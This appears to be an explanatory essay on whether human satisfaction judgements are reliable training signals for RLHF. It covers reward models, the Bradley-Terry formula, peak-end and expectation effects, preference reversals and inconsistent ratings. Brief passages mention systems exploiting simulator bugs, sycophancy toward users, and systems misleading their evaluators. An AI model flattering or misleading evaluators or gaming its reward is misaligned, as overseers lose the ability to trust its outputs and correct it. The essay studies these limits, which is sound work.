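# Can people judge how satisfied they are with a completed task, and does this limit what AI systems learn from their feedback?

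## How AI systems learn goals from judgements of finished work

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgements of finished work. A person reads an answer, looks at a picture or watches a simulated robot, then scores the result, gives it a thumbs up or down, or chooses between two results. Developers use many such judgements as a training signal, adjusting the system so that its results earn better ones. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn programs that only continue a text into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

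The evaluator may be the user who wanted the work done or a rater whom the developer pays. The evaluator gives a satisfaction report, which stands in for the result's underlying utility, meaning how well it serves what the person wants. Nobody can observe that utility directly, and the report can differ from it. The evaluator may give a different verdict on another day, may be consistently biased, or may lack a fact that would change the verdict. The system learns from the report in every case.

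### Why many tasks have no ready-made score

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. This works well for games, since an Atari game keeps a score and a match of Go has a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the company DeepMind, points out that ordering food, answering email, writing software and running a business have no such score. The objective exists only in the intentions of the user, who often understands it only implicitly.

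Writing a scoring formula by hand tends to go wrong. A system can score highly in surprising ways that differ only in whether they fit the user's intentions. Developers want it to find solutions nobody had thought of, such as move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a Go match and no human would have recommended, but they do not want it to collect points by exploiting a bug in the simulator. Leike and colleagues give the BLEU score, a standard automatic measure of translation accuracy, as an example of a formula that yields degenerate results once a system optimises it directly.

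For some tasks, it is hard to see what a formula would measure. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. This question doesn't have a right answer in the way that a question about who is president of the United States does. It depends on which poem readers like more, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask them.

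### The feedback loop

Leike and colleagues divide the problem in two. The system learns what to achieve from people's judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it.

First, a system produces results, typically two answers to the same request if it is a chatbot, and an evaluator reports on them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this step as y = f(H, x, ε), where the report y depends on the human H, the results x and random noise ε. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model and usually itself a language model, to give each result a single number, adjusting it until its scores match the evaluators' reports as closely as possible. Finally, the original system produces new results, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning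 makes high-scoring results more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because without it language models often start producing nonsense that scores well. They can then collect reports on the new results and repeat the process.

Before a chatbot learns from people's judgements, developers train it on carefully chosen questions with answers, so that it replies to a request instead of carrying on the text. This is the first step in Lambert's description of the method that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

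Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning requires far more attempts than people could judge. Learning one Atari game, for example, could take weeks of play. The reward model uses a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would judge attempts that no one has seen. Users also don't have to work out which of many actions led to a good outcome, because they judge only the outcome. However, training then pushes the system towards a prediction of what an evaluator would report, which can differ from what evaluators actually reported and from what the user wants.

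### Two assumptions behind the method

Leike and colleagues state two assumptions behind their agenda. One is that a system can learn user intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has handled fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog in a photograph, when given enough labelled examples. The analogy with photographs is weaker than it looks, because people can label cats almost without error, which makes the training data reliable. The labels for intentions are satisfaction reports, whose accuracy is in doubt.

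The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Lambert gives a similar intuition as a core reason why preference data work so well, saying that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This assumption matters a great deal because, if it holds, people can train systems to do things that they could not do themselves.

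Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is easier than producing it, except when the only possible results are "yes" and "no". Producing an answer then takes no effort, while judging it takes as much work as solving the question. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. That is plausible, but the evaluator must be able to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive.

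They also list kinds of task whose outcomes people can hardly evaluate without help:

- extremely technical ones, such as machine code;
- highly complex ones, such as a corporate network or a folded protein;
- results with a very large number of dimensions, such as the internal activations of a neural network;
- actions with delayed effects, such as the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem;
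- anything else that is unfamiliar to humans.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes recursive reward modelling for tasks that users struggle to evaluate directly, such as those with delayed effects. In this method, systems trained on simpler tasks help the user to evaluate harder ones. The paper's examples are exotic, but ordinary tasks fall into the same categories. Mortgage advice also has delayed effects, and the person who receives it may be delighted with it for years before those effects appear.

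The assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it can also hold for tasks that evaluators often judge wrongly. Checking a contract is easier than drafting one, for example, but most clients still cannot do it well. Leike and colleagues do not claim that success is assured. They consider only one system serving one user and set aside the question of whose preferences should count when people disagree.

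### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

The two main ways to give feedback are to rate a single result, say from 1 to 5, and to compare two or more results and say which is best. Ratings carry more information, but people are not good at giving them. Casper and colleagues report that ratings take more mental effort than comparisons, vary more between evaluators, and shift with the order in which results appear. Evaluators are often unsure what a given score is supposed to mean.

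Lambert describes training on comparisons as common practice and says ratings are mostly kept as extra information. In many interfaces, people also indicate how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". In an early project, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but trained its reward model only on which answer people preferred.

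The reward model has to produce scores while the data hold only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The most common one, according to Lambert's chapter on reward models, is the Bradley-Terry model, which has served since the 1950s, as Sun, Shen and Ton note, to rate skill and predict wins in board games and sports. It gives the probability that an evaluator prefers result A to result B:

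P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two results, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that evaluators will choose A about 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict an even chance. If the evaluator in the data chose B, training moves the two scores closer together.

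The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. It has no threshold above which a result counts as good. The data don't supply one either because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one result is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are worth 1, and evaluators always see this. Actions of type B are worth 10, but evaluators notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise take them to be worth 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons and comes out as the preferred type. Ratings of the same actions would average 1 for A and 4 for B, which still undervalues B but ranks it first.

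### What a satisfaction report contains

The Bradley-Terry formula is an evaluator model, that is, an assumption about how underlying utility produces the reports that people give. It allows for some inconsistency, since evaluators may split over a close pair. It has no term for evaluators who consistently prefer the worse result. If they reliably mistake length for quality, the fitted scores will reward length. A fuller account of a report needs another term:

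satisfaction report = underlying utility + systematic error + random error

Systematic error, or bias, shifts scores in a consistent direction, while random error does not. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, but its confident tone adds 2 points with almost every evaluator. Mood and fatigue also move individual scores up or down, typically by 1.5 points, so a single report might be 4 or 9. Averaging 100 independent reports reduces the typical random error tenfold, to 0.15, so the average lands very near 7. Ten thousand more reports would reduce the random error further but leave the 2-point bias.

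Missing information is a separate fault, although it adds to the same total error. An evaluator who does not know that a program fails on large files will score it as though it worked. Everyone else who sees only the same demonstration will do the same, so the error is systematic. But it does not come from any preference among the evaluators, and asking them to be more careful would not help, because they need to see the program run on a large file.

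Comparing two results removes errors that affect both equally. A lenient evaluator who adds 2 points to everything makes the same choices as a strict one. An error that affects only one result, like the bonus for a confident tone, still distorts the comparison.

The sum is a simplification, and it assumes that there is a definite utility for a report to get wrong. Lambert notes that preferences change with experience, that they are influenced by how an interface displays choices, and that some behavioural economists doubt whether preferences exist as anything more than a tool of measurement. It is not obvious what would count as an error in judging the goldfish poems, whereas someone satisfied with a pipe repair is mistaken if the pipe still leaks. The decomposition is easiest to justify when later events can show that a satisfied evaluator was mistaken.

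### The user and the paid rater

A user judges a result against their own purpose, but a paid rater has only a stranger's request and the developer's written instructions to go by, and so has to guess part of what the user wanted. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, while applications also collect feedback from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or a choice between two answers. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request and records which one the user picks. Depending on the application, a company may train on its users' choices or only use them to compare models.

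Users are not necessarily better evaluators than paid raters. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers. Someone else might be less open to sycophancy, a system's tendency to flatter users or agree with what they already believe. But paid raters have weaknesses too. Many earn a fixed sum per example, which Casper and colleagues observe gives them a reason to cut corners, and OpenAI has described choosing raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Judgements still differ, with raters in three well-known projects agreeing with one another or with the researchers in 63% to 77% of cases.

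### Which faults better methods could cure

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which nobody could fully overcome without switching to a different method. The table lists the ten problems that concern human feedback itself. Its right-hand column, which is not part of the original classification, relates each problem to the decomposition above.

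| Problem with human feedback | Casper and colleagues | Main effect on the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are unrepresentative or hard to instruct well | Tractable | Systematic error |
| Some evaluators hold harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Systematic error |
| A malicious evaluator can poison the data | Tractable | Deliberate systematic error |
| People make simple mistakes through haste or inattention | Tractable | Random error, or systematic if many make the same slip |
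| Evaluators do not see everything that matters | Tractable | Missing information |
| The examples collected differ from real use | Tractable | Few reports on cases that matter |
| People cannot evaluate difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Systematic error, often of unknown direction |
| A system can mislead its evaluators | Fundamental | Systematic error in the system's favour |
| Budgets force a choice between cost and quality | Fundamental | More error of any kind |
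| Richer kinds of report take more effort to give | Fundamental | Less information per report |

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They class careless mistakes as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, though never eliminate them. They also class the problem of evaluators who do not see everything as tractable, which seems optimistic. They concede that a person with full access to the facts, but too little time to study them, is in much the same position as one without access. Giving evaluators more time costs money, and they class budget limits as a fundamental problem.

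The survey holds that developers can use changes within RLHF to ease many of the problems it calls fundamental, and should cover what remains with other safety measures. Still, difficult tasks and misleading results, the two problems that bear most directly on whether people can judge finished work, are both in this class.

### Human feedback in the training of 2026

In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the central method for refining the leading language models. By 2026, Lambert was calling it one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the right format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. This check does not depend on an evaluator's satisfaction.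 Reinforcement learning as a whole accounts for a growing share of the computing that frontier models need.

*Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on training models to give feedback on essays, argues that an automatic check with a single yes-or-no rule can't capture what makes feedback good, while human preferences can handle such work but are highly subjective. It uses a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A second AI model judges whether the feedback meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, feedback that meets the first and last earns 4/6, or about 0.67. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics and related signals matter in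 large-scale training.

Developers also use AI models instead of people to compare outputs. Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF go without it and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, states that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, even though developers now add synthetic data generated from written statements of how a model should behave. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve the company's models, but gives no figure for how much those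 selections count in training.

The newer methods also require human decisions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when an answer can be verified, developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. Rubrics make those decisions explicit, but they depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them.

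## How a person decides how satisfied they are

An evaluator usually reports satisfaction after the work is finished, so the report depends on memory. It also depends on what the evaluator expected and how the question is worded. Psychologists have studied these influences for decades, mostly with gambles, cold water and medical procedures rather than AI systems. Their results explain some of the systematic error in satisfaction reports, though the error is probably smaller than the most famous experiments suggest.

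### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

Economists usually infer how much people value something from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a decision. They contrast it with experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

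People can report experienced utility from moment to moment, which gives a series of instant utilities. They can also look back and evaluate the whole episode, which gives its remembered utility. To show that a memory is wrong, one needs a standard to hold it against, and Kahneman and colleagues propose total utility:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value zero. They prove that this formula follows from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its value, improving one moment never makes the episode worse, and replacing one part with a better part improves the episode. An hour of steady pain therefore counts twice as much as half an hour, and the order of good and bad moments doesn't matter.

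That last consequence looks doubtful, since a strenuous walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the tennis has already lowered the instant utility of the walk, so the effect is already included in the formula. They also limit the formula to cases where a separate value judgement has established that pleasure and pain are a relevant standard. That standard is reasonable for a painful medical examination, but much less so for a tax return.

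A score given to finished work resembles remembered utility, and a choice between two answers reveals decision utility. The underlying utility that developers want to measure is broader than pleasure, since a correct tax return helps its owner even if preparing it was tedious. Research on pain is still useful because psychologists can compare a person's later judgement of the pain with a record made at the time, which is rarely possible with judgements of work.

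### The peak-end rule

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

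Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. So did 24 of 37 students in a second group, who did not rate their discomfort during the trials. In the first group, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

The students tended to say, wrongly, that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. Just over half of them knew that it had lasted longer, but whether they knew had little to do with which trial they chose. One student muttered, when he compared the durations, that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

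Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Suppose two people rate their discomfort from 0 to 10 every five minutes:

| Episode | Ratings | Sum | Mean | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5.0 | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 |
| Longer | 2, 5, 8, 5, 3 | 23 | 4.6 | (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 |

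The longer episode contains more discomfort, but the rule predicts that it will leave the better memory. Varey and Kahneman had found this pattern in 1992, when people who read a stranger's ratings judged 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer episode also has a lower mean, so someone who judged by average intensity would make the same mistake. The mistake comes from neglecting duration and doesn't require giving the ending extra weight.

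Patients also neglect duration when they rate pain afterwards. In a study published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman recorded the pain of 154 people undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up stones in the body with shock waves. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients' later ratings of total pain correlated 0.67 with the average of their peak pain and their pain at the end (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.03 with duration.

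Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a gentler ending would make patients remember a colonoscopy as less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a standard procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The second group rated the final minutes as less painful, at 1.7 against 2.5 out of 10. They also remembered slightly less total discomfort, at 4.4 against 4.9 out of 10.

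The researchers hoped that better memories would bring more patients back for later examinations. Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings, so it is weak evidence that the ending affected whether patients returned.

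In the same trial, average pain predicted memory better (0.56) than either the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) alone. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end experience and later evaluation. The overall average correlated about as strongly with later evaluation, while duration had almost no effect. People therefore seem to remember fairly well how intense an experience was, but to leave out how long it lasted.

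The peak-end rule is hard to separate from plain averaging because people with bad worst moments usually have bad averages too. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, a study of everyday life. They asked 1,889 people how they felt four or five times a day for four weeks, then asked them to look back. Peaks and ends influenced the retrospective reports more than their share of the average would justify. But the size of the effect depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst week mattered more than any single moment. Scharbert and colleagues report that earlier research typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.80 between momentary and retrospective reports of well-being.

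It is uncertain how far this rule applies to judgements of an AI system's work. The experiments that Kahneman and colleagues reviewed in 1997 used short episodes that were either pleasant or unpleasant throughout, and the people in them were passive. If the rule does apply, a user who spends three frustrating hours with a coding assistant and ends with a working program may report more satisfaction than the wasted time warrants. Memory should matter less when someone rates a short answer that is still on the screen.

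Seeing both options together can also prevent the mistake. Kahneman and colleagues describe unpublished experiments in which people almost always picked the record with less pain when they chose between a long and a short record of discomfort, although most followed the peak-end rule when they judged such records one at a time. The students in the cold-water study also compared two experiences, but they did so from memory. A side-by-side comparison helps if it shows the evaluator the feature that people neglect when they rely on memory.

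### Satisfaction and expectations

Two people can receive the same result and remember it equally well, but differ in satisfaction because they expected different things. Marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out the standard account of this in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In his model, satisfaction depends on people's expectations, which provide a baseline, and on whether they find the result better or worse than expected, which he calls disconfirmation. He tested the model by surveying people before and after a federal flu vaccination programme, and found that disconfirmation helped to explain how satisfied they were.

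A simplified version of the model shows how the two parts interact. Let E be the expected quality of a result, P its perceived quality, and a and b the weights on expectation and disconfirmation:

satisfaction = aE + b(P - E) = bP + (a - b)E

Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and two users both judge a translation's quality to be 7 out of 10. The user who expected a 5 has a satisfaction of 0.4 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The user who expected a 9 has a satisfaction of 0.4 × 9 - 0.8 × 2 = 2.0. The second user is less satisfied, even though both consider the translation equally good. Only the order of these satisfaction scores is meaningful.

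If a were larger than b, high expectations would raise satisfaction instead. This happens when people see what they expect to see, as someone might admire a mediocre wine because of its label. The model therefore doesn't predict whether a developer who promises a lot will get better or worse ratings, because that depends on whether users can tell that the result falls short. Oliver asked people directly how the outcome compared with their expectations instead of subtracting one score from another, so the formula simplifies what he measured.

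Expectations make scores hard to compare across people and over time. A user might give five stars to the first chatbot answer they see, but only three to the same answer once they are used to chatbots and expect more. Asking one user to compare two answers directly avoids much of this problem, since they bring the same expectations to both. This fails if the first answer sets the standard by which they judge the second.

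Whether expectations cause an error depends on what the report is meant to measure. The disappointed user's report accurately describes a feeling, but it is a biased measure of how good the translation is.

### Preferences that people construct

The accounts so far assume that people already have a judgement to report, even if memory or expectation has distorted it. Experiments on gambling raise the possibility that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the preference they form.

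In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same expected value. In a typical pair from this research, one bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance of losing $1. The other gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. On average, the safer bet pays $3.86 and the riskier one $3.85.

When people choose between such bets, they often take the safer one, but when they price each bet separately, they often put a higher price on the riskier one. A person who does both has contradicted themselves. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

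Carelessness alone would produce contradictions in both directions, but the opposite reversal was rare, so the pattern is a systematic effect of the method of asking. One explanation is that people naming a sum of money give more weight to the sums in the bet, so the $16 prize stands out, while people choosing between bets look for a reason to prefer one, and a near-certain win is a good reason. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the finding, partly by having people play for real money, but they still found the reversals.

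Slovic argued more generally in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people facing unfamiliar or complex choices build a preference on the spot rather than recall a stored value. Their strategy for doing so varies to suit the question. On this view, there is no special reason to treat either the choice or the price as the true preference.

The choice between ratings and comparisons may therefore affect which answers are judged better. Suppose evaluators give more weight to features that are easy to put on a scale, such as length or the number of examples, when they score answers separately, but give more weight to a single decisive fault when they choose between two answers. A developer would then get two different rankings of the same answers, and collecting more reports of either kind would not show which was right. The gambling experiments do not show that this happens with AI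 outputs, but they do show that agreement within one method is poor evidence that the method is valid.

Judgements that people construct when asked are not necessarily arbitrary. Almost anyone will prefer a bet that pays $16 to the same bet paying $4, however the question is put. Construction affects the answer most when the options are close, or when each is better in a different respect. Developers also need human judgement most in these cases, because obvious errors are easier to catch by other means.

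### What people know about their own reasons

Developers sometimes ask evaluators to explain their judgements, hoping to learn more from the reasons than from a score. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned how well people know such reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

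Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about what would be a plausible reason. If so, someone else could guess much the same explanation. In later experiments on choice blindness, people defended choices they had not made.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than it seems. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in a 2014 review that shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed no worse than the last. A shopper who followed that rule would end up choosing the right-hand pair, but its position wouldn't be their reason, so they would be correct to deny that it was. They might also be able to describe the rule if asked. Still, a shopper who said the right-hand pair had a better knit was wrong, because the knit was the same.

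Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people often misidentify the reasons for their judgments, people could still be right about whether they are satisfied. Someone can know that an answer pleases them without knowing that its confident tone is the cause. If they credit the answer's accuracy instead, a developer who reads their explanation may believe that the evaluator checked the facts.

### How much self-reports predict

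The strongest evidence that satisfaction scores have some value, despite the results of these experiments, comes from *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, a 2022 paper by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald. They used surveys that followed people in three countries over several decades, with about 700,000 observations. Respondents gave a single number for how they felt about each of several things, such as their job, home or partner, and Kaiser and Oswald looked at what the same people did next.

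People who gave lower satisfaction scores to their job, neighbourhood or partner were more likely to leave later. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point drop went with a broadly similar change in behaviour along most of the scale. A single rating of feelings also predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. This is surprising because the points on the scale have no agreed definition.

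Later studies have also weakened some of the best-known evidence against such scores. In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those interviewed on rainy days, which suggested that a passing mood could affect how people judge their whole lives. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction in survey data from more than a million Americans. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine attempts to reproduce effects of mood on life satisfaction judgements and found small effects at most.

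Fritz Strack and colleagues reported in 1988 that the order of questions also affected students' answers. Students' happiness with life was almost unrelated to how often they went on dates when they were asked about life first, but closely related to it when they were asked about dating first. However, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined the studies of such effects in 2005 and found that question order usually mattered little. People seem to consider much the same parts of their lives whatever the previous question was.

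However, people's satisfaction with their job or life is easier to judge than their satisfaction with a chatbot's answer, because they have years of experience to draw on rather than perhaps thirty seconds of reading. The findings show that people can use a numerical scale consistently, but not that they can use it well to rate something they have barely examined.

A person's rating can also predict what they will do without measuring what they would want to know. In the colonoscopy trial, none of the pain measures recorded during the procedure significantly predicted whether patients came back, but their memories did. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Patients relied on memory both to rate the procedure and to decide whether to return, so the rating and the decision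 would agree even where the memory was wrong. Similarly, a user's rating of a financial adviser may predict very well whether the user stays with the adviser but be a poor measure of whether the advice was sound.

### What a satisfied person could be wrong about

A satisfaction report could be about at least three things, and whether it is mistaken depends on which one. Suppose someone who can't sleep because of a noisy neighbour asks an AI system to write a letter of complaint. The system writes a cutting letter, and the user is delighted with it.

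The report may describe how the user feels. They are unlikely to be badly wrong about being delighted at the time, although they may misremember it a month later, as the students misremembered the cold water. A record made then and there can reveal this kind of error. If the developer only wants to know whether users enjoy the letters, an honest report made right away is close to the best possible evidence.

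A person's report of satisfaction may instead be about how well the result serves their goal. For example, a user who asks for a letter to a noisy neighbour wants quieter nights, but the letter might start a feud. The user can be sincerely delighted with the letter and still be wrong, because they are predicting how the neighbour will react. Later events can show this, though people who know how something turned out tend to let the outcome influence their view of the original decision. Most of what developers call quality also concerns how well the result serves the goal, including whether code works and whether advice is true.

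A third possibility is that the report stands for what the user would endorse on reflection. The letter might work perfectly, and the user might still come to regret humiliating an elderly man over his television. They were right about how they felt and about the letter's effect on the noise, but they no longer think the goal was worth pursuing in that way. Measuring the noise could not reveal this error. The user would discover it only by reconsidering, which they may never do.

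In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin makes a related distinction between ways of valuing something. A person may be disposed to choose it, desire it, believe it is good, or take pleasure in it, and can do one of these without the others. He proposes testing any set of values that developers might want an AI system to serve by asking whether a life that scored highly on those values would be good for the person living it.

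Pleasure alone does not seem to be enough for a good life. Butlin refers to the Experience Machine, an imaginary device from the philosopher Robert Nozick that would give its user any experience they liked. Many philosophers think it would not provide a good life. Someone in the machine who believed they had written a great novel would be mistaken, though they would be right about how they felt. A system that aimed only at high reports of pleasure would not favor actually writing the novel over falsely believing one had.

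Reflection does not settle every case either. At the end of the cold-water study, Kahneman and colleagues write that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but people who have been through both versions generally prefer to repeat the longer one. Experience normally makes a choice better informed, but here the preference comes from a faulty way of evaluating the experience. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

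### Whether people discover their values or change them

People describe an old preference in two ways. Someone might say that they thought they wanted a career in law but were mistaken. On this discovery view, there was a fact about what they valued all along, and they learned it. They might instead say that they did want a career in law but no longer do. On this change view, the earlier preference was accurate when they held it, and a different one has replaced it.

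Economists have tended to favour something close to the view that people discover preferences they already have. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that many apparent changes of taste are changes in skill or circumstances. They suggested that a person who comes to love classical music after years of listening has become better at getting pleasure from it, while the underlying taste for that pleasure has stayed the same. Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Under this hypothesis, people would give strange answers in experiments because they lack that practice and feedback.

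Slovic's account fits this poorly, since it treats unfamiliar preferences as products of the question. Experiments with unpleasant noises give Slovic's account limited support. Participants heard a loud sound for ten seconds, and also heard the same ten seconds followed by four seconds of a quieter version. They tended to prefer repeating the longer one, and this preference persisted over a series of ten decisions. But the pairs came in quick succession and nobody pointed out the mistake, so this was not really the kind of practice Plott had in mind.

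The choice between these views affects how to treat conflicting reports. Suppose a user says they prefer chatty answers in January and terse ones in June. If the user has discovered what they wanted, the January reports contained errors, and a system that learns from them should give them less weight. If the user has changed, the January reports were correct at the time but are now out of date. Another user who is like this one was in January may still want chatty answers.

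The record of choices is the same whether the January reports were wrong or the user's preference changed, so it can't be used to tell which happened. Knowing what caused the shift helps. If the user learned that the chatty answers contained more mistakes, the earlier preference rested on a false belief, and it is natural to call it an error. If they grew tired of the style, the January reports were not wrong. Many cases fall between these, and people would disagree about whether a given reaction distorts their values or is part of them.

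This test also relies on knowing why the preference changed, and the user's explanation may be a plausible guess. Someone who says they stopped liking chatty answers because of the mistakes might have changed their mind because a colleague made fun of them. It would be safer to check whether the chatty answers contained more mistakes and whether the user could have noticed.

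## Inconsistent judgements and what they do to the learned reward

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the reports behind RLHF do not express a preference at all. In a public dataset of human feedback, they found an evaluator who had typed "Hello" and scored the same chatbot reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A change of mind is a much less plausible explanation for these scores than it would be for someone who likes chatty answers in January and terse ones in June.

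The effect of such contradictions depends on how common they are and whether they cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of reports. The best-known figures for inconsistency are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Errors that many evaluators share do considerably more damage than purely random contradictions, whose effect is limited even when they are common.

### Scores that contradict each other

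Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets. PRISM contains scores that people gave to chatbot answers during conversations. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In an appendix check that used a far larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs are chosen.

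Both figures include differences that are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs involved the same answer. In the rest, the person was scoring different answers, almost always to the same question, and different answers should get different scores. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so its figure comes from seven pairs of similar requests. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful. The total of 240 appears to include about 106 cases in which the evaluator scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as expected.

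The remaining three pairs are a fairer test because the two requests in each pair differ only in wording. People scored the two within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

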